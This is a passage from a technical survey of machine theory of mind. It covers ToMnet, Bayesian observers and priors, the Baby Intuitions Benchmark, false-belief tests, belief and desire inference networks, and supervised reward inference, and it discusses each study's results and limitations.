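ToMnet learned to approximate these forecasts. Its two-number character embedding arranged the targets by how often they had taken each action, and the exact calculation needs only those counts. Rabinowitz and colleagues say this is unsurprising, given what was already known about inference and meta-learning.

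They also trained a ToMnet on both species together. This observer has to infer both the target's species and how that particular target behaves. If the population is split evenly between the two species, the exact forecasts are as follows.

| Times the target has taken the same action, and no other | Habitual species only | Erratic species only | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
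| 1 | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

An observer can't infer the species from a single step, because each action is equally probable in both species before any observation. The forecast of 0.61 is therefore the average of 0.96 and 0.25. If the target repeats its action on the next step, the probability that it is habitual rises from 0.5 to 0.79, and if it does something else, the probability falls to 0.05. ToMnet learned this two-level structure from the mixed population, and Rabinowitz and colleagues describe the result as hierarchical inference.

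When they tested each ToMnet on the other species, its forecasts were worse than those of a ToMnet trained on that species. The formula shows how much worse an ideal observer would be. These are the expected losses for its next forecast after one observed step:

| Population used in training | Loss on habitual targets | Loss on erratic targets |
|---|---|---|
| Habitual only | 0.21 | 3.50 |
| Erratic only | 1.40 | 1.60 |
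| Half of each | 0.57 | 1.86 |

An observer trained on habitual targets scores far worse on erratic ones than the 1.61 it would get by treating every action as equally likely. It does so because it is 96 per cent sure that a target will repeat its action, and erratic targets do that only a quarter of the time. An observer trained on erratic targets makes a milder mistake, learning too slowly from habitual ones.

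### The nearest of four objects

The same calculation applies when the targets have preferences. Suppose a target in a room with four objects takes the nearest one, which is red. It may prefer red, or it may dislike walking so much that it takes whatever is closest.

Suppose a simulator has 100 agents. Twenty try to walk as little as possible, so they always take the nearest object. The other 80 each have a randomly chosen favourite and will walk any distance to get it. For about 20 of these 80, the favourite happens to be the nearest object. If the target takes the nearest object, the posterior probability that it is trying to minimise walking is therefore 20 / (20 + 20) = 0.5.

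If only five of the 100 agents find walking costly, about 24 of the other 95 still take the nearest object, and the posterior probability that the target finds walking costly falls to 0.17. If 50 find it costly, the probability rises to 0.8. An assistant choosing between fetching a red object from the far end of the house and handing over the nearest object would be 83 per cent confident that the target likes red in the first case and 20 per cent confident in the second. The target did the same thing in both cases, so the difference comes from the proportions someone set in the simulator.

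More observations help only if they are of the right kind. If red is also the nearest object in the next room, both types of agent take it, so the posterior stays where it was. This remains true after 50 such rooms, although the observer forecasts the target's choice correctly in every one of them. A single room with red at the far end settles the matter, because only an agent that likes red will walk to it. (With agents that make errors, it would take a few such rooms.)

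Rabinowitz and colleagues ran a version of this experiment in which 20 per cent of the goal-directed targets received a penalty of 0.5 per step instead of 0.01, so these targets generally went for the closest object. ToMnet received up to five complete past episodes. If a target had taken a long path to an orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would go for orange from anywhere in a new maze. ToMnet assigned a lower probability to a repeated choice of green when a target had reached a green object by the shortest path, and mostly predicted that the target would take something nearby.

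This caution matches the calculation for a population with 20 per cent costly walkers. The researchers did not vary that percentage, so the experiment doesn't show directly how much ToMnet's caution depends on it. The experiment with the two random species is better evidence on this.

Unlike the imaginary agents, ToMnet's agents with a high movement penalty also had a favourite object, which gave most of them a reward of nearly 1. Each step carried a penalty of 0.5, so reaching the favourite justified one extra step but not two. Their behaviour therefore seldom revealed the favourite, and predicting that they would go to a nearby object was nearly always enough to keep the loss low. An assistant that can carry objects to such an agent would need to know the favourite, because the agent would no longer have to weigh the object against the walk.

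The prior also determines what an observer concludes about objects the target did not choose. In ToMnet's training population, hardly any target has a second choice. A Bayesian observer who uses that population as a prior and sees the student eat at the Mexican truck will conclude that he cares little for Korean food, even though nothing he did suggests this.

### Testing on agents outside the population

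ToMnet's training and test episodes mostly came from the same distribution. Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) therefore designed the *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* so that its test scenarios combine things that the training episodes show only separately.

The benchmark consists of animations of simple shapes moving around a gridworld. An episode begins with eight familiarisation trials, in which an agent behaves in a consistent way. A test trial follows, with either an expected or an unexpected ending. As in *AGENT*, a model passes if it finds the unexpected ending more surprising. There are five sets of tasks:

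- *Preference.* The agent repeatedly goes to one of two objects, always in roughly the same place, and then the objects swap places. It should follow the object.
- *Multi-agent.* A new agent appears in the test trial. The observer should not assume that it shares the first agent's preference.
- *Inaccessible goal.* Barriers surround the preferred object. Only then is it unsurprising that the agent goes to the other one.
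- *Efficiency.* An agent that has walked round a barrier should take a direct path once the barrier is gone. The observer should not expect this of an agent that took detours when nothing was in its way.
- *Instrumental action.* The agent fetches a key to remove a barrier. It should ignore the key when no barrier blocks its goal.

The expectations come from earlier studies of infants. In one, infants of five and nine months watched a hand reach repeatedly for a ball on the left instead of a bear on the right. After the toys swapped places, the infants looked longer when the hand reached left for the bear than when it reached right for the ball. Gandhi and colleagues did not show their own animations to infants, so the networks' scores can only be compared with what infants did in similar situations, often with richer displays.

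The training set has 28,000 episodes, all with expected endings. In 10,000 of them an agent walks to a single object, and in another 10,000 it chooses between two objects very close to its starting point. The remaining 8,000 show agents replacing one another, or an agent that has to unlock a barrier around itself. A model could learn about walking from some episodes and about preferences from others, but no episode requires an agent to walk a long way to the object it prefers.

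Gandhi and colleagues tested three main networks with designs inspired by ToMnet. Two predicted the agent's actions; one processed the familiarisation trials with a recurrent network and the other with a simpler feedforward network. The third predicted the next frame of the video. All three learned the training tasks. The table gives their test accuracy in per cent, along with that of a Bayesian model from *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022).

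| Task set | Actions, feedforward | Actions, recurrent | Video | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 | 99.7 |
| Multi-agent | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 | 99.2 |
| Inaccessible goal | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 | 99.7 |
| Efficiency | 88.8 | 82.5 | 83.1 | 96.0 |
| Instrumental action | 67.0 | 77.9 | 79.9 | 98.5 |

On the preference task, the recurrent and video networks performed at chance. In about 70 per cent of trials, they predicted that the agent would go to the closer object, regardless of which object it had preferred before. The feedforward network scored well below chance because it treated the agent's goal as a place and predicted that the agent would return to the old location.

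The high efficiency scores are partly misleading. The networks predicted short paths very well, but the recurrent and video networks predicted them even for agents that had taken needless detours. On that part of the task they scored 57 and 50 per cent.

Every training episode with two objects showed a consistent preference, so a wrong mix of agents does not explain the networks' failures on the preference task. The networks predicted those episodes correctly but did not generalise to longer walks. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that the part of the network that processes the familiarisation trials could not handle sequences longer than those in training. The derivation leaves this case open, because the test histories had never occurred in the training population and so training had not determined what the networks would predict from them.

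### A prior that someone wrote down

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model does not have to generalise in this way, because it explicitly specifies how agents behave. Each agent has a probability of choosing each object as its goal, with a flat Dirichlet prior (α = 1) over these probabilities. It also has an efficiency β, which is one of five values from 0.2 to 0.8. On each trial, the agent picks a goal and approaches it according to the Boltzmann model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model updates its beliefs about the goal probabilities and β from trial to trial.

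The formula for the random agents also explains the model's success on the preference task, with goals in place of actions. After an agent has chosen the same one of two objects eight times, the probability that it will do so again is (1 + 8) / (2 + 8) = 0.9, regardless of the object's location or distance. For a new agent, the probability goes back to 0.5. If barriers surround the preferred object, the model removes it from the possible goals and rescales the remaining probabilities, so the other object gets a probability of 1. The model assigns a low β to an agent that took needless detours, so further detours don't count as unlikely. It scored 96.6 per cent on the trials with such agents.

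The comparison isn't quite fair to the networks. The model received exact positions and identities, while the video network had to work from pixels. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also wrote the rules of the gridworld into the model, including what keys and locks do. They tuned the final step, which turns the model's surprise into a plausibility rating, on 220 artificial episodes that included implausible behaviour, whereas the networks had seen only plausible behaviour. They also designed the model after the benchmark's five questions were known and gave it a component for each.

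A more informative experiment would sample a large population of agents from the Bayesian model and train a network on them. If the derivation holds in practice, the network's outputs should come close to the model's. Neither paper reports such a test, so the benchmark is clearer evidence for the value of a good prior than for a defect of neural networks.

The explicit model is easier to adjust. Anyone who thinks eight consistent choices deserve more than 90 per cent confidence can change α from 1 to 0.1 and get 99 per cent. Making the same change in a trained network requires altering the simulator and retraining. In both cases the number is still an assumption about agents, and the benchmark does not test whether it suits real people.

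### Widening the population

An obvious response is to train on as many types of agent as possible. Ortega and colleagues give a limit on what this costs an ideal observer. The population's probability for any history is a sum over types, so it is at least as large as the contribution of the target's own type:

P(h) ≥ P(θ) × P(h | θ)

Taking negative logarithms shows that the observer's total loss over the whole history exceeds that of an observer who knew the type from the start by at most

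−log P(θ)

The bound on total extra log loss, −ln P(θ), is 0.69 for a type that makes up half the population, 4.6 for one agent type in 100, and 9.2 for one in 10,000. It grows slowly as types become rarer, and because it applies to the total, the extra loss per step becomes negligible over many observations. If a type is missing from the population, P(θ) is zero and the loss has no limit. By this measure, diversity is worthwhile because a large population adds a little loss on every target but protects against very large errors on unusual ones.

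But the disadvantage comes mostly at the beginning, and a theory-of-mind network is meant to work from a few observations. In the experiment with random agents, including the erratic species lowers the forecast for a habitual target from 0.96 to 0.61 after one step. An assistant that acts only when it is 90 per cent sure could act after that step if trained on the narrow population, but would have to wait if trained on the mixed one. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how likely the assistant is to meet an erratic target, which it cannot learn from the simulator.

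A wide population is also harder to learn. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* showed this by adding sources to a transformer's training data. The ideal forecast becomes less sharp, and the network may also approximate it less accurately.

Diversity affects the inference of wants differently, and the limit on the loss doesn't apply there. Suppose the simulator has 20 agents that dislike walking, 80 that have a favourite object, and 20 more that would willingly walk to their favourite but are so short-sighted that they only find the nearest object. After the target takes the nearest object, about 20 agents of each type remain, so each type has a posterior of one third. The agents that dislike walking and the short-sighted ones behave identically, so watching them walk will never distinguish them, even though the first type needs objects brought closer and the second needs to know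 where its favourite is.

Adding the short-sighted agents to the training population rightly makes the observer less certain, because the narrower population had ruled out short-sightedness without any evidence against it. An assistant may therefore be confident about what someone wants because its simulator left out other explanations. A researcher can't detect this by checking forecasts, because an observer trained on either population can predict the target's walks equally well once it has seen enough of them.

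No training population includes every kind of agent, so it also matters how an observer responds to agents outside it. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that agents trained in the standard way treat new situations as if the uncertainty were known. They can be unsure which familiar type they face, but they do not allow for an unfamiliar one. The paper proposes changes to meta-training that make agents act differently where they lack knowledge, and reports that these changes worked in basic decision experiments. Those experiments are much simpler than inferring what someone wants.

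Ortega and colleagues suggest changing the share of each type in the training population according to how well the network performs on it. If types the network handles badly become more common in training, it trades some accuracy on the usual targets for fewer large errors on the rest. The shares then no longer estimate how common each type is in the world, so the network's posterior describes a deliberately pessimistic population. This can suit an assistant for which one bad mistake outweighs many small delays, but the method can only increase the share of types already in the simulator.

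## Inferring beliefs and testing the inference

To help an agent that is too short-sighted to find its favourite object, an assistant has to work out what the agent believes as well as what it wants. False beliefs make this harder, because the agent's next action is then difficult to predict from the state of the world.

### The Sally-Anne test

Psychologists use a short story to test whether children understand false beliefs. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The psychologists then ask the child where Sally will look when she comes back. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move. A child who answers "the box" has given the marble's actual location instead of where Sally believes it is. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the first test of this kind in 1983, and children usually learn to pass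 it between the ages of four and six. Infants and apes can't answer the question, so researchers observe where they look in anticipation, or whether they seem surprised by where the person searches.

The test works because it separates two predictions that usually agree. When Sally's belief is true, an observer who tracks only the marble predicts her search as well as one who tracks her beliefs.

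### False beliefs in a gridworld

Rabinowitz and colleagues built a version of the false-belief test for ToMnet, using the mazes in which a target has to reach a subgoal before taking its preferred object. When the target stepped on the subgoal, the other four objects had a 10 per cent chance of instantly swapping places at random. The target could see only the 5 by 5 window of squares around it, so it could miss a swap, in which case it carried on as before and corrected its course later. ToMnet received the whole maze as input, including every swap. To predict the target's next step, it had to distinguish this input from what the target could see.

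The researchers trained ToMnet on 40 targets with a memory and tested it on 40 others. They first set up scenes by hand in which the target saw its preferred object, had to walk away from it to reach the subgoal, and would normally turn back afterwards. A swap made the target much less likely to turn back if the object's old position was within two squares of the subgoal, but had no effect on the target's next step if it was further away. ToMnet's predictions followed the same pattern.

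A second test used swaps in randomly generated mazes. The researchers measured how much a swap changed the target's action probabilities and how much it changed ToMnet's predictions of them. ToMnet correctly predicted that distant swaps would matter less than near ones, but it did not learn a sharp boundary at the edge of the target's view, so it still predicted some reaction to swaps the target could not have seen. An assistant with this fault would overestimate what people know, and might not tell someone that the thing they are looking for has moved.

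ToMnet also predicted that targets would correct their course later. When the researchers trained it on targets with windows of different sizes, it learned to infer from a target's past behaviour how far that target could see.

The researchers were most surprised that the pattern stayed the same when the training mazes contained no swaps at all. They conclude that an observer can learn it just by watching competent agents with a limited view, and do not credit ToMnet's architecture. Ordinary episodes probably already contain the necessary information. A target that has not yet found its favourite object does not head for it, even if the object is just outside its field of view. A network can learn from this that things out of view don't affect the target's next step, and the same rule gives roughly the right forecast after a swap. But this rule is about what the target can see, and a network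 could follow it without representing a false belief.

Behaviour can also be misleading about what a target has noticed. The targets with larger windows often reacted slowly. In one example, a target's preferred object appeared directly above it, in full view, but the target's next step hardly changed. It turned towards the object only on the step after that. Rabinowitz and colleagues suggest that such targets can wait because the object stays in view. An observer that judged by the first step alone would wrongly conclude that the target had not seen the object.

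### Training on reported beliefs

A forecast of the next step does not state what the target believes. Rabinowitz and colleagues therefore added another output to ToMnet, the *belief head*. They first trained the targets to report, at every step, a probability for each possible location of each object. There are 122 possibilities per object: the 121 squares of the maze, and the possibility that the object is absent. ToMnet then learned to predict these reports from the target's behaviour, with the loss

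belief loss = −sum over k and s of b_k(s) × log(predicted b_k(s))

where b_k(s) is the probability that the target gives to object k being at location s. The correct answer is the target's belief, even when it is false. ToMnet can see where the object really is, but it gets a high loss if it reports that location for a target that missed the swap.

ToMnet learned to predict that a visible swap would change the target's beliefs and that an invisible one would not. It also predicted more false beliefs for targets with smaller windows, although the boundary was again soft. Its character embeddings separated blind targets and those with 3-by-3 windows from the rest, but hardly distinguished 7-by-7 windows from 9-by-9 ones, because targets with those two sizes behave almost identically.

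A target's reports do not influence its actions. The two are separate outputs of the same memory, so the belief head learned to predict the reports, which could differ from whatever guides the actions.

Rabinowitz and colleagues give two reasons why the method will probably not scale. First, it needs the beliefs of others as training data. A simulated target can report all its beliefs at every step, but people reveal theirs only occasionally. The researchers suggest that an observer might learn from its own beliefs instead, though this data could be biased and noisy. Second, nobody can list a belief about every aspect of the world. Representing beliefs about five objects in a small maze already takes 610 numbers, and a kitchen contains far more things that someone could be wrong about. People infer another person's belief about a particular thing when they need to, and the researchers suggest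 that a network might do the same by querying an embedding for specific beliefs.

### Separate outputs for desires and beliefs

Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, also train their network on beliefs from a simulator, but the network has to use its belief estimates to make forecasts. They can therefore change an estimate and see what happens to the forecast.

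Their simulated pedestrians walk around a campus with 24 destinations, four in each of six categories: classes, food, study, socialising, exercise and home. All the destinations are open, but a walker may believe that some are closed. The simulator follows this causal graph:

preferences → category → destination ← beliefs

destination → path

On each walk, the simulator draws a category from the walker's preferences, and then a destination in that category from those the walker believes are open. For example, a walker might normally choose among the four food places with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If she believes the first is closed, the probabilities of the other three rise to 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17. The walker then takes a path to the destination that is close to the shortest one.

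The network has three encoders. One reads ten of the walker's past paths, another reads five recent paths, and the third reads the current path so far. The *desire head* uses the ten past paths to estimate the walker's preference for each destination. The *belief head* compares the past and recent paths, because someone who used to visit a café often but has stopped may think it is closed. The *goal head* then predicts the current destination:

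destination probabilities = G(desire estimates, belief estimates, current path)

G is a small neural network. It has no direct access to the earlier paths, so the walker's history can affect the prediction only through the 24 desire and 24 belief estimates.

Doering and colleagues trained the network on 2,040 walks by 15 walkers. The simulator supplied the true preferences, beliefs and destinations during training but not during testing. They tested the network on 480 walks by the same 15 walkers and 480 by 15 new ones.

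### Predicting the destination

The researchers compared the network with five alternatives:

- *Visit frequency* ranks destinations by how often the walker has gone there, and ignores the current path.
- *Informed inverse planning* combines visit frequencies with a Boltzmann model of how people walk towards a destination. This model closely matches the simulator, so the researchers treat its accuracy as an approximate upper limit.
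- *Path only* is a network that sees just the current path.
- *Path and history* has the same three encoders as the structured network but no training on desires or beliefs.
- *Unrestricted* also has the same encoders, and trains on the same desires and beliefs, but its goal head reads the encoders directly.

The table gives the percentage of walks for which each method ranked the true destination first.

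| Method | Known walkers, half of path | Known walkers, 90% of path | Known walkers, full path | New walkers, half of path | New walkers, 90% of path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit frequency | 12.3 | 12.3 | 12.3 | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| Path only | 28.0 | 51.5 | 44.4 | 26.5 | 50.6 |
| Path and history | 31.5 | 47.2 | 45.8 | 28.8 | 45.2 |
| Unrestricted | 31.5 | 48.8 | 47.9 | 27.5 | 46.0 |
| Structured network | 36.3 | 58.5 | 55.6 | 36.1 | 60.4 |
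| Informed inverse planning | 34.8 | 67.7 | 93.1 | 40.4 | 71.3 |

Given the full path, the structured network is right in 55.6 per cent of cases and the inverse planner in 93.1 per cent. This gap has little to do with mental states, since a full path ends at the destination and so the input already contains the answer. The network averages over all the steps of the path, which reduces the weight of the last one, and its accuracy falls slightly when the input grows from 90 per cent of the path to all of it.

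Half-way along the path, the network is slightly ahead for known walkers, at 36.3 per cent against the planner's 34.8, a difference of about seven walks out of 480. For new walkers, the planner leads by four percentage points. This is a good result for a network that was not given a model of how people walk. But it was trained on the true preferences and beliefs of simulated walkers, which no one could collect from real pedestrians.

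It is less clear whether separating desires and beliefs makes the forecasts more accurate. The structured network was more accurate than the unrestricted one throughout the table and on most tests with combinations of false beliefs that neither had seen in training. For known walkers at half of the path, for example, it scored 34.4 per cent against 28.5. But when the researchers repeated the training with five random seeds instead of three, the unrestricted network scored higher, at 25.3 per cent against 19.6. They conclude that the main benefit of the structure is that someone can edit the estimates, not that it predicts better.

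### Good forecasts without beliefs

The desire head estimated the walkers' preferences fairly well, but the belief head did much worse. It classified 76.1 per cent of the walkers' beliefs correctly. A program that always answered "open" would have scored about 86 per cent, because walkers believe, on average, that only about three of the 24 destinations are closed. Doering and colleagues therefore use the F1 score for false beliefs, which is high only if the network finds most of the places a walker thinks are closed and seldom marks others as closed. The belief head's F1 was 33 per cent on the validation set and 39 per cent on the test set.

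The researchers point out that always answering "open" gives an F1 of zero, but their list of training conditions allows for baselines that are harder to beat. Marking every destination as closed gives an F1 of 24 per cent. Nine destinations are closed in at least two of the eight conditions, and always marking those nine as closed gives about 41 per cent if the conditions are equally common. This does as well as the trained network without using the walker's behaviour.

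So the belief head may have learned mostly a prior over which places walkers in this population think are closed, rather than how to infer an individual's beliefs. Another test supports this. When the researchers gave the goal head a different walker's belief estimates, its predictions hardly changed. However, for most groups of walkers and places, the belief head's estimated probability of "closed" was higher when the walker did believe the place was closed, so it seems to detect individual beliefs weakly.

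The researchers also trained on walkers with more false beliefs, up to half of all destinations, and the F1 rose to 52 per cent. They take this as evidence that the low score came from a lack of examples. That is probably part of the reason, but F1 also rises automatically when the class being detected is more common. In the new data, marking everything as closed would give an F1 of 46 per cent.

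Doering and colleagues trained a version of the network without the belief head or the encoder for recent paths. Its accuracy at predicting destinations was within one percentage point of the full network's, and sometimes slightly higher. Removing the desire head instead lowered accuracy substantially. The researchers explain that a false belief changes a walker's destination only if it concerns a place she would otherwise have chosen, which seldom happens when few places are affected.

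A network that doesn't estimate beliefs can forecast behaviour as well as one with a belief output, so accurate forecasts are not evidence that a network has inferred what people believe. An assistant's developers could easily miss this problem, because the forecasts would look fine until someone acted on a false belief and needed to be told it was false.

### Editing the estimates

If a network has separated desires from beliefs, changing its estimate of either one should change its forecast in the same way that a real change in that desire or belief would change the walker's behaviour. Doering and colleagues tested this by editing the estimates while leaving the current path unchanged.

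For desires, they replaced a walker's estimated preferences with those typical of another category. For someone heading to a class, for instance, they substituted the preferences of someone looking for food. Halfway along the path, this raised the probability of the new category by about 15 percentage points for known walkers and 13 for new ones. With artificial preferences that put all the weight on one category, the increases were about 34 and 33 points. The effect was statistically significant for at least 27 of the 30 category pairs in every version of the test.

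To test beliefs, the researchers marked the walker's true destination as closed and the other places in its category as open, using only walks to one of the walker's three favourite destinations. In the simulator, nobody goes to a place they believe is closed, so the probability of this destination should fall to zero. It fell by 1.5 percentage points for known walkers and 2.4 for new ones. When the researchers averaged the results for each walker to allow for repeated walks by the same person, the effect was no longer clearly significant for known walkers (p = 0.052) but was still significant for new walkers (p = 0.0006).

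Edited desires moved the forecasts far more reliably than edited beliefs did, although the two percentages are not directly comparable, because one is for a whole category and the other for a single destination. The goal head gave the belief estimates little weight, which was probably appropriate because they were so inaccurate during training. As a result, it can't properly use a correct belief entered by hand.

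These edits show only that the goal head responds to its inputs, and it would respond the same way if the original estimates were wrong. A harder test is whether the edited forecast matches what the walker would do, and an inferred reward would have to pass a similar test. Doering and colleagues made the same change to the simulated walker, let the simulator draw a new destination, and compared it with the network's edited forecast. The two agreed in 6 to 22 per cent of cases, depending on the type of edit and the data. The simulator's destination was among the network's top five in 33 to 47 per cent of cases, compared with 21 per cent for five random places.

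Desire edits did best when the training data contained many false beliefs, with exact agreement of 18 to 22 per cent, against 6 to 8 per cent for belief edits. With few false beliefs, agreement was 8 to 10 per cent for both kinds of edit, and marking the walker's destination as closed made the network very slightly more likely to predict that the walker would go there. The researchers describe their results as controlled consistency, and say they do not establish that the network can fully predict how behaviour would change.

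### Hidden layers named after mental states

Some networks have parts named after beliefs and desires but no training that would make those parts match their names. *HiVAE* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, describes one such network. It takes part of a path across a campus map with 3,185 locations, passes it through three hidden layers called belief, desire and intention, and then predicts the destination. The training data came from 100 simulated walkers who each took 1,000 walks.

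The researchers measured HiVAE's forecasts with the *Brier score*, which is 0 for a perfect forecast and 2 for complete confidence in the wrong destination. After a quarter of the path, HiVAE scored 0.10, compared with 0.86 for ToMnet and 0.89 for the better of two Bayesian models. This large advantage is puzzling because the first quarter of a walk usually leaves many destinations open, yet HiVAE's score hardly improves after that. The network also treats all walkers identically, so it's unclear how it could identify the destination so early.

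The three layers together predicted better than the belief layer alone or the belief and desire layers without intention. But the simulated walkers took the shortest path to what they preferred and had no false beliefs, so a belief layer had nothing to infer beyond the map. Doering and colleagues acknowledge that the layers are not grounded in mental states. They propose further training objectives to give each layer its intended meaning, such as making the desire layer similar for paths with the same destination.

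### Labels from an experiment with people

Oguntola, Hughes and Sycara (2021), in *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind*, partly worked around the lack of belief labels by using 75 recordings of people playing a search-and-rescue mission in Minecraft. Players had ten minutes to earn as many points as possible by treating victims in a damaged building. A signal beeped once near a room with an ordinary victim and twice near one with a critical victim. The experimenters told only some players what the beeps meant, and only some that critical victims took longer to treat but earned more points. What each player had been told therefore provided a reliable label for part of what that player knew.

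Oguntola and colleagues trained a network to predict which room or victim a player would go to next. They used a fixed rule to model the player's beliefs about the building, rather than training the network to infer them. Under this rule, the player is at first certain of whatever they have seen, then gradually becomes less certain. A standard route-finding algorithm linked intentions to actions, so the network learned only the step from beliefs to intentions.

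The researchers trained that step with *concept whitening*, which assigns individual dimensions of a hidden layer to concepts chosen in advance. The ten concepts covered the time remaining, what the player could see and what the experimenters had told the player.

| Concepts used in training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 73.0 |
| View, time and knowledge | 84.0 |
| View and time | 69.2 |
| View only | 41.2 |

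Using all ten concepts made the network more accurate and easier to interpret. When the concepts were poorly chosen, it did far worse than with none, probably because the technique forces the network to organise its hidden layer around concepts that leave out information it needs. Initialising the network from one trained without concepts reduced the damage, but the view-only version still reached only 54.9 per cent. The test set had only about 15 recordings.

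Oguntola and colleagues suggest that an assistant could use the concepts to decide how to help. If a player walks past a room with a victim, and the most active concept is that the player does not know what the beeps mean, the assistant could explain the beeps. They did not test this with players, but they showed that a simple classifier could tell from the concepts alone, with 93 per cent accuracy, whether the network was predicting a door, an ordinary victim or a critical one. This links the concepts to the network's predictions, but does not establish that the knowledge concepts correctly identified what each player had been told.

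### Beliefs about beliefs

People also have beliefs about what others believe. If Oliver thinks that Jack still expects to find the keys in the drawer, Oliver has a *second-order* belief. An assistant may need to infer such beliefs when several people work together, for example to understand why Oliver has not told Jack that the keys have moved.

*Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* (Wang and Wang, 2025) examines whether a network can learn to answer questions about second-order beliefs without being trained on them. Wang and Wang generated written versions of the Sally-Anne story with several characters, objects and containers, trained a language model from scratch to answer questions about what one character believes, and tested it on second-order and third-order beliefs. The stories describe what happens, so the model does not have to infer anything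 from how an agent acts.

The model answered almost all first-order questions correctly. In stories with three containers, where guessing would be right a third of the time, it correctly answered 56 to 79 per cent of second-order questions and 46 to 69 per cent of third-order questions, depending on the complexity of the stories. The largest model, with 1.1 billion parameters, exceeded 80 per cent on both. Wang and Wang conclude that networks can generalise from first-order to higher-order beliefs without more advanced skills.

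Random guessing is a weak baseline here because many questions that mention two people don't require reasoning about both. If Oliver and Jack together watched someone move the keys, "Where does Oliver think Jack thinks the keys are?" has the same answer as "Where does Jack think the keys are?", so a model could ignore Oliver and still be right. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) makes this objection to higher-order tests in general and proposes counting how many different events a question depends on instead of how many people it mentions. Wang and Wang's model had learned to answer first-order questions almost perfectly, so ignoring the extra names could account for at least some of its success on higher-order questions.

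## Training a network to output rewards

The networks described so far output forecasts and, in some designs, estimates of beliefs or preferences. A network can also learn to output an agent's reward function, which an assistant needs to compare options, if its training connects rewards to behaviour. Some researchers train on recordings labelled with the true reward behind each one. Others collect unlabelled behaviour on many tasks and assume that the observed agents were good at them. An agent can also set itself goals, practise reaching them, and learn from recordings of its own attempts.

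### Learning from labelled rewards

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a network using states labelled with their rewards. The training set contains many tasks, each with its own reward function. Each task has some trajectories of the target, which record what happened but not the actions, and a separate list of labelled states. The trajectories identify the task. The labelled states need not appear in the trajectories, so they can include states that the target never visited but the assistant might.

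The network has two parts. A *task encoder*, f, turns the trajectories into an embedding ψ of 256 numbers, and a *reward head*, g, uses ψ to predict the reward of any given state:

ψ = f(τ1, …, τN)

predicted reward of state s = g(s, ψ)

The encoder does much the same job as ToMnet's character net. Because the reward head takes one state at a time, nobody has to write a formula for the reward function in advance.

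Each training step picks 16 tasks and draws some trajectories from each. The encoder computes ψ for each task, the reward head predicts the rewards of the labelled states, and the algorithm adjusts both parts together to reduce the squared error:

loss = average over tasks and states of (predicted reward − true reward)²

After training, the network can predict rewards from a new target's trajectories alone. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then searches for the policy that maximizes the predicted reward. Predicting the rewards is fast, but learning a policy from them can be slow. For the harder of the two robot tasks below, each new policy took 10 million simulated steps to learn.

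Suppose that, among all training tasks in which the target behaved in a certain way, a state is worth 10 in half of them and 0 in the rest. If the network predicts x, its average loss is

½ (10 − x)² + ½ x² = 25 + (x − 5)²

which is lowest at x = 5. In general, squared loss leads to the *posterior mean*, the average of the possible rewards weighted by their posterior probabilities. A log loss would lead to the probabilities themselves.

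The mean is enough to choose a policy, because the return is a sum of rewards, and the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations:

E[R(s0) + γR(s1) + …] = E[R(s0)] + γE[R(s1)] + …

A policy's expected return is the same whether we average its return over all possible reward functions or calculate it from the mean reward function. Ramachandran and Amir showed this for finite sets of states, and Schwarzer and colleagues extended it to continuous ones. So if an assistant must commit to one policy and will learn nothing more about what the person wants, its best choice is the policy with the highest expected return under the mean reward function.

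### The proof and what it assumes

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that their method is *asymptotically Bayes-optimal*, meaning that as the number of training tasks grows, the expected return of the resulting policies approaches the highest achievable from the same trajectories.

The first step of the proof shows that the average loss on the training data approaches the true average loss for all possible network weights at once. The weights with the lowest training loss therefore give predictions that approach the posterior mean, in every state and for every set of trajectories that can occur. The second step is the argument about sums above. The third step bounds the effect of the remaining errors. If the predicted reward is wrong by at most δ in every state, the policy loses at most 2δ / (1 − γ) in expected return. With γ = 0.9, as in the experiments, an error of 0.1 could reduce the expected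 return by up to 2, in tasks where the reward for a single step is between −3 and 3.

The proof needs these assumptions:

- The states, observations, actions and network weights all lie within closed and bounded ranges, and returns are bounded.
- The network's predictions change gradually with the state and the trajectories, at a rate that has a common limit for all possible weights.
- The network is able to represent the posterior mean, and training finds the lowest possible squared error.
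- The labelled states cover every state that the assistant could reach.
- Trajectories and rewards come from the same joint distribution in training and in deployment.

The first assumption is harmless in practice. The second and third are stricter. Nobody can guarantee that training a neural network finds the lowest error, and a reward that jumps at the moment of success is hard to fit with gradual predictions. A developer can work towards the fourth by labelling more states. The last covers how common each reward function is and how targets with it behave. That behaviour has to stay the same, but nobody needs to know or model it. The proof also doesn't establish how many tasks are enough.

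### Bad demonstrations by a robot arm

Schwarzer and colleagues tested the method on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In *reach*, the arm must move its gripper to a goal position, which differs between tasks. In *pick-place*, it must pick up an object and carry it to the goal. The score is 0 if the gripper or object stays as far from the goal as it started, and 1 if it is at the goal. Scores are averaged over every time step, including those spent moving to the goal, so even policies trained on the true rewards scored only 0.96 on reach and 0.90 on pick-place.

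The demonstrations were deliberately poor. In some, the gripper headed for the goal but often turned towards a random location. In others, it went straight to a wrong point that depended on the goal by a fixed rule, which at its extreme gave the goal's mirror image. In the "hard" demonstrations, the gripper circled a mirror image of the goal. The pick-place demonstrations also included gestures, in which the arm reached towards the goal without picking anything up.

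Given 100 gestures per task, the network inferred rewards that led to a score of 0.82 on pick-place. Three standard imitation methods scored zero or less. This is unsurprising, because they assume that demonstrations show how to do the task, which the gestures don't.

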